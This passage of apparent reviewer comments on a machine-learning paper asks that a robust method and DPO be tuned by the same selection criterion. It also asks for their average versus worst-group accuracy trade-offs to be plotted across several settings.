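The paper should also state how it chose the settings. Selecting by average accuracy tends to make a robust method's loss in average accuracy and gain in worst-group accuracy both look small, while selecting by worst-group accuracy makes both look larger. DPO should get the same search over β, learning rate and stopping point, using the same criterion. Ramesh and colleagues' language model experiment does not meet this standard, because its learning-rate schedule depended on a different loss for each method.

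Testing each method at a single setting gives only one point on its trade-off between average and worst-group accuracy. Plotting these two accuracies for the robust method and DPO at several settings each would show whether the robust method achieves combinations that a well-tuned DPO cannot.
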